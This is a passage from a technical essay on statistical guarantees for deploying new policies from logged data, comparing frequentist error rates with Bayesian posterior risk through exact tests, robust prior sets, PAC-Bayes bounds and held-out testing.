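Choosing among many policies also raises the error rate, no matter how large the log is. With flat priors and very large trials, at least one of ten independent candidates slightly worse than the baseline passes in about 40% of datasets.

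Models with many parameters raise a further difficulty. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters*, demonstrates it with an infinite list of unknown numbers, each with a normal prior and one noisy measurement. Freedman compares the posterior distribution of the Bayes estimate's total squared error with how that error actually varies over datasets. The two do not converge. The posterior overstates the variance, and as the data increase, its centre is sometimes too high and sometimes too low by arbitrarily many standard deviations.

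This happens for almost every list drawn from the prior itself, so it can happen even when the prior is correct. A correct prior gives the right error rate on average over environments, but not in each one.

Freedman extends the warning to models with a large but finite number of parameters, where the data outweigh the prior only if the sample is large relative to that number. An MDP with 50 states and five actions, for example, has 12,250 free transition probabilities. He advises anyone who wants frequentist coverage in an infinite-dimensional problem to calculate it. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) claims to refute this lesson by showing that certain confidence sets derived from credible sets are valid in the limit even in infinite-dimensional models. That result is more hopeful, but a hospital can't use a theorem about limits to find the error rate for the log it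 has.

### A prior that reproduces the exact test

In the trial, one prior makes the two guarantees agree exactly at every sample size. It is the Beta(0, 1) distribution, with density proportional to 1/θ. The area under this curve is infinite, so it isn't a real probability distribution, and statisticians call it improper. With at least one success, though, Bayes' rule still gives a proper posterior:

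$$\theta^{-1} \cdot \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{20-k} = \theta^{k-1}(1-\theta)^{20-k}$$

This is a Beta(k, 21 − k) distribution. To see why it matches the exact test, draw 20 random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The k-th smallest of them also has a Beta(k, 21 − k) distribution. It is below 0.5 exactly when at least k of the 20 numbers are below 0.5, which is a binomial event. Hence

$$P(\theta < 0.5 \mid k) = \sum_{j=k}^{20} \binom{20}{j}\, 0.5^{20}$$

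The left side is the posterior failure probability. The right side is the p-value of the exact test, which is the probability that a candidate with θ = 0.5 achieves at least k successes. Both sides equal 5.8% for 14 successes and 2.1% for 15.

An owner who uses the exact test therefore acts like a Bayesian with a very pessimistic prior. Using this prior instead of the uniform prior has the same effect as removing one success from the record.

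This prior is hard to defend as a statement of belief, since it puts unlimited weight near θ = 0. It also depends on the owner's plan for ending the trial, which a Bayesian's prior shouldn't. If the owner had planned to stop at the sixth failure, the matching prior would be Beta(0, 0). In a related case that Little mentions, the p-value from Fisher's exact test for comparing two unknown success rates also corresponds to an odd choice of prior.

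### Requiring safety under a set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a set of priors and allows action only if the posterior failure probability is at most δ under every one. Peter Walley developed a general theory of such sets. One version for the trial includes every Beta prior with a weight of s episodes, whatever its mean. The worst case is the limit in which all s prior episodes count as failures, which gives a Beta(k, 20 − k + s) posterior.

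At s = 1, this limit is the Beta(0, 1) prior. The exact test is therefore equivalent to requiring a posterior risk of at most 5% under every Beta prior that weighs as much as one episode. Larger values of s quickly become expensive:

| Weight s of the priors, in episodes | Successes required out of 20 | Pass rate at θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 15 | 41.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 23.8% |
| 8 | 19 | 0.8% |
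| 12 | more than 20 | 0% |

With s = 12, even a perfect record can't justify deployment.

Sets of priors can also secure coverage in an MDP. For each environment M, include a prior that gives M a probability m and spreads the rest over the alternatives. The algorithm can deploy a policy that is bad in M only if the posterior probability of M is at most δ. The data must then favour the alternatives over M by a factor of at least m(1 − δ)/((1 − m)δ). If M is the true environment, Markov's inequality limits how often this happens:

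$$P(F \mid M) \;\le\; \frac{1-m}{m}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The right side equals δ when m = 1/(2 − δ), which is 51.3% at δ = 0.05. A set that contains such a prior for every environment therefore gives a full coverage guarantee, no matter how the algorithm searched for its policy.

In the trial, each prior in such a set could give 51.3% of the probability to one value of θ below 0.5 and spread the rest uniformly. The largest posterior failure probability is about 9% at 16 successes and 2.4% at 17, so the rule requires 17 successes, while the exact test requires 15. If an action doesn't appear in the log, the data can't reduce the probability of a harmful environment that differs only in that action. The rule therefore never relies on that action, however much data the log contains about other actions.

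The set now prevents deployment unless the data are strong evidence against every environment in which the new policy would fail. It no longer represents anyone's beliefs, because nobody thinks that each possible disaster is more likely than not.

### A prior that affects only the tightness of the bound

Outside knowledge can help without weakening coverage if it determines how an algorithm divides δ. With ten candidates and 20 episodes each, an equal division of δ = 0.05 requires 17 successes from every candidate. A team that has a favourite before the trials begin can lower the favourite's threshold to 15, which uses 2.07%, and leave the other nine at 17, which together use 1.16%. The total is 3.23%, which is within the 5% limit. If the favourite has θ = 0.7, its chance of passing rises from 11% to 42%. The limit holds even if the favourite is a poor choice.

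PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to any distribution over policies. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The analyst chooses a prior distribution P over policies before seeing the data, then uses the data to choose another distribution Q. Let ρ̂(π) be an unbiased estimate of policy π's return, the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1. A standard bound states that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of datasets, every Q satisfies

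$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}[\rho(\pi)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}[\hat\rho(\pi)] - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how much Q differs from P. If Q selects a single policy to which P gave probability w, the divergence equals ln(1/w). With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.063 for a policy with a prior probability of one half, 0.084 for one in a thousand, and 0.102 for one in a million.

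An analyst whose prior P almost ruled out the best policy therefore needs a somewhat larger estimated improvement. A bad prior doesn't make the guarantee false, because P describes where the analyst expects to find good policies, not which environments are real. But the proof holds only if the analyst chooses P without looking at the log.

The bound has two practical limitations. First, it applies to the average return of policies drawn from Q. If Q is spread over several policies, the organisation would have to draw a new one for each episode to achieve that average. If it drew one policy and kept it, that policy could be worse than the baseline. Second, the bound requires scores between 0 and 1. Importance-weighted returns can be much larger, and truncating them at c multiplies the margin by c. With c = 10, a margin of 0.063 becomes 0.63, which is too large for most uses. Bounds that use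 the observed variance can reduce the margin.

### A Bayesian proposal and a test on held-out data

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to choose a policy with a Bayesian method on one part of the logged data, then use a concentration bound or exact test on the rest to decide whether to accept it. Thomas and colleagues' guarantee holds for candidates from any source, so a wrong prior can't raise the error rate above δ.

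A good prior can make this plan much more effective. In the earlier example with 200 episodes and one good candidate among ten, the owner used 40 episodes for the search and picked the good one 27% of the time. Suppose knowledge from earlier projects rules out seven of the bad candidates. The owner can then use 13 episodes on each of the other three and will pick the good one 76% of the time. If that knowledge is wrong and all three are worse than the baseline, the chosen one will still pass the test in at most 5% of datasets.

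In Jin and Egami's method for limiting harm to individuals, any model of the outcomes, including a Bayesian one, can likewise supply the scores behind the p-values. In randomised experiments, the limit on harm holds even if the model is wrong. If the model's estimates approach the truth as data accumulate, the policy's average outcome also approaches the best that the limit allows. With observational data, the guarantee is approximate, and any harm above the limit disappears in large samples only if the analyst correctly estimates either the outcomes or how people came to receive the treatment.

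Passing a held-out test doesn't provide a posterior guarantee, but the owner can add one by also rejecting any policy for which P(F | D), calculated from the whole log, exceeds δ.

### Objections from both sides

Someone who only needs coverage can object that the posterior condition rejects good candidates based on an opinion. With a Beta(3, 7) prior, the combined rule in the trial requires 17 successes. A candidate with θ = 0.7 gets 15 or 16 successes in 31% of trials. It would pass the exact test in those trials, but the combined rule rejects it because the owner's prior is pessimistic.

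Bayesians can reply that the error rate isn't as objective as it looks. Little gives an example in which one treatment has 170 successes and 2 failures and another has 162 successes and 9 failures. The standard chi-squared test gives a one-sided p-value of 1.6%, Fisher's exact test gives 3.0%, and the chi-squared test with a correction for small samples gives 3.2%. At δ = 0.02, only the standard chi-squared test of these three would approve a switch to the better-looking treatment. Frequentists disagree about which test is right because they disagree about which features of the data to hold fixed across imagined repetitions. Under one conventional prior, the posterior probability that the better-looking treatment is actually worse is 1.3%, though another prior would change that number.

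The coverage condition can also forbid the decision that minimises a Bayesian's expected loss. Kaplan and Zhuo show that acting when the posterior failure probability is at most α minimises expected loss if the loss is 1 − α for a false approval and α for a missed improvement. At α = 0.05, the loss from deploying a bad policy is 19 times the loss from missing a good one. With 14 successes and a uniform prior, deployment has an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.039, or 0.037, while keeping the baseline has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.961, or 0.048. An owner who trusts the prior should therefore deploy the candidate, but the coverage condition forbids it.

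An owner with the same losses but no prior, who wants to minimise the expected loss in the worst environment, would use a different rule. Kaplan and Zhuo show that this rule is approximately a test with an error rate of α. If the Bayesian rule's error rate is far from α, no single rule can be best by both standards. Kaplan and Zhuo suggest reporting both analyses and considering which standard matters for the decision.
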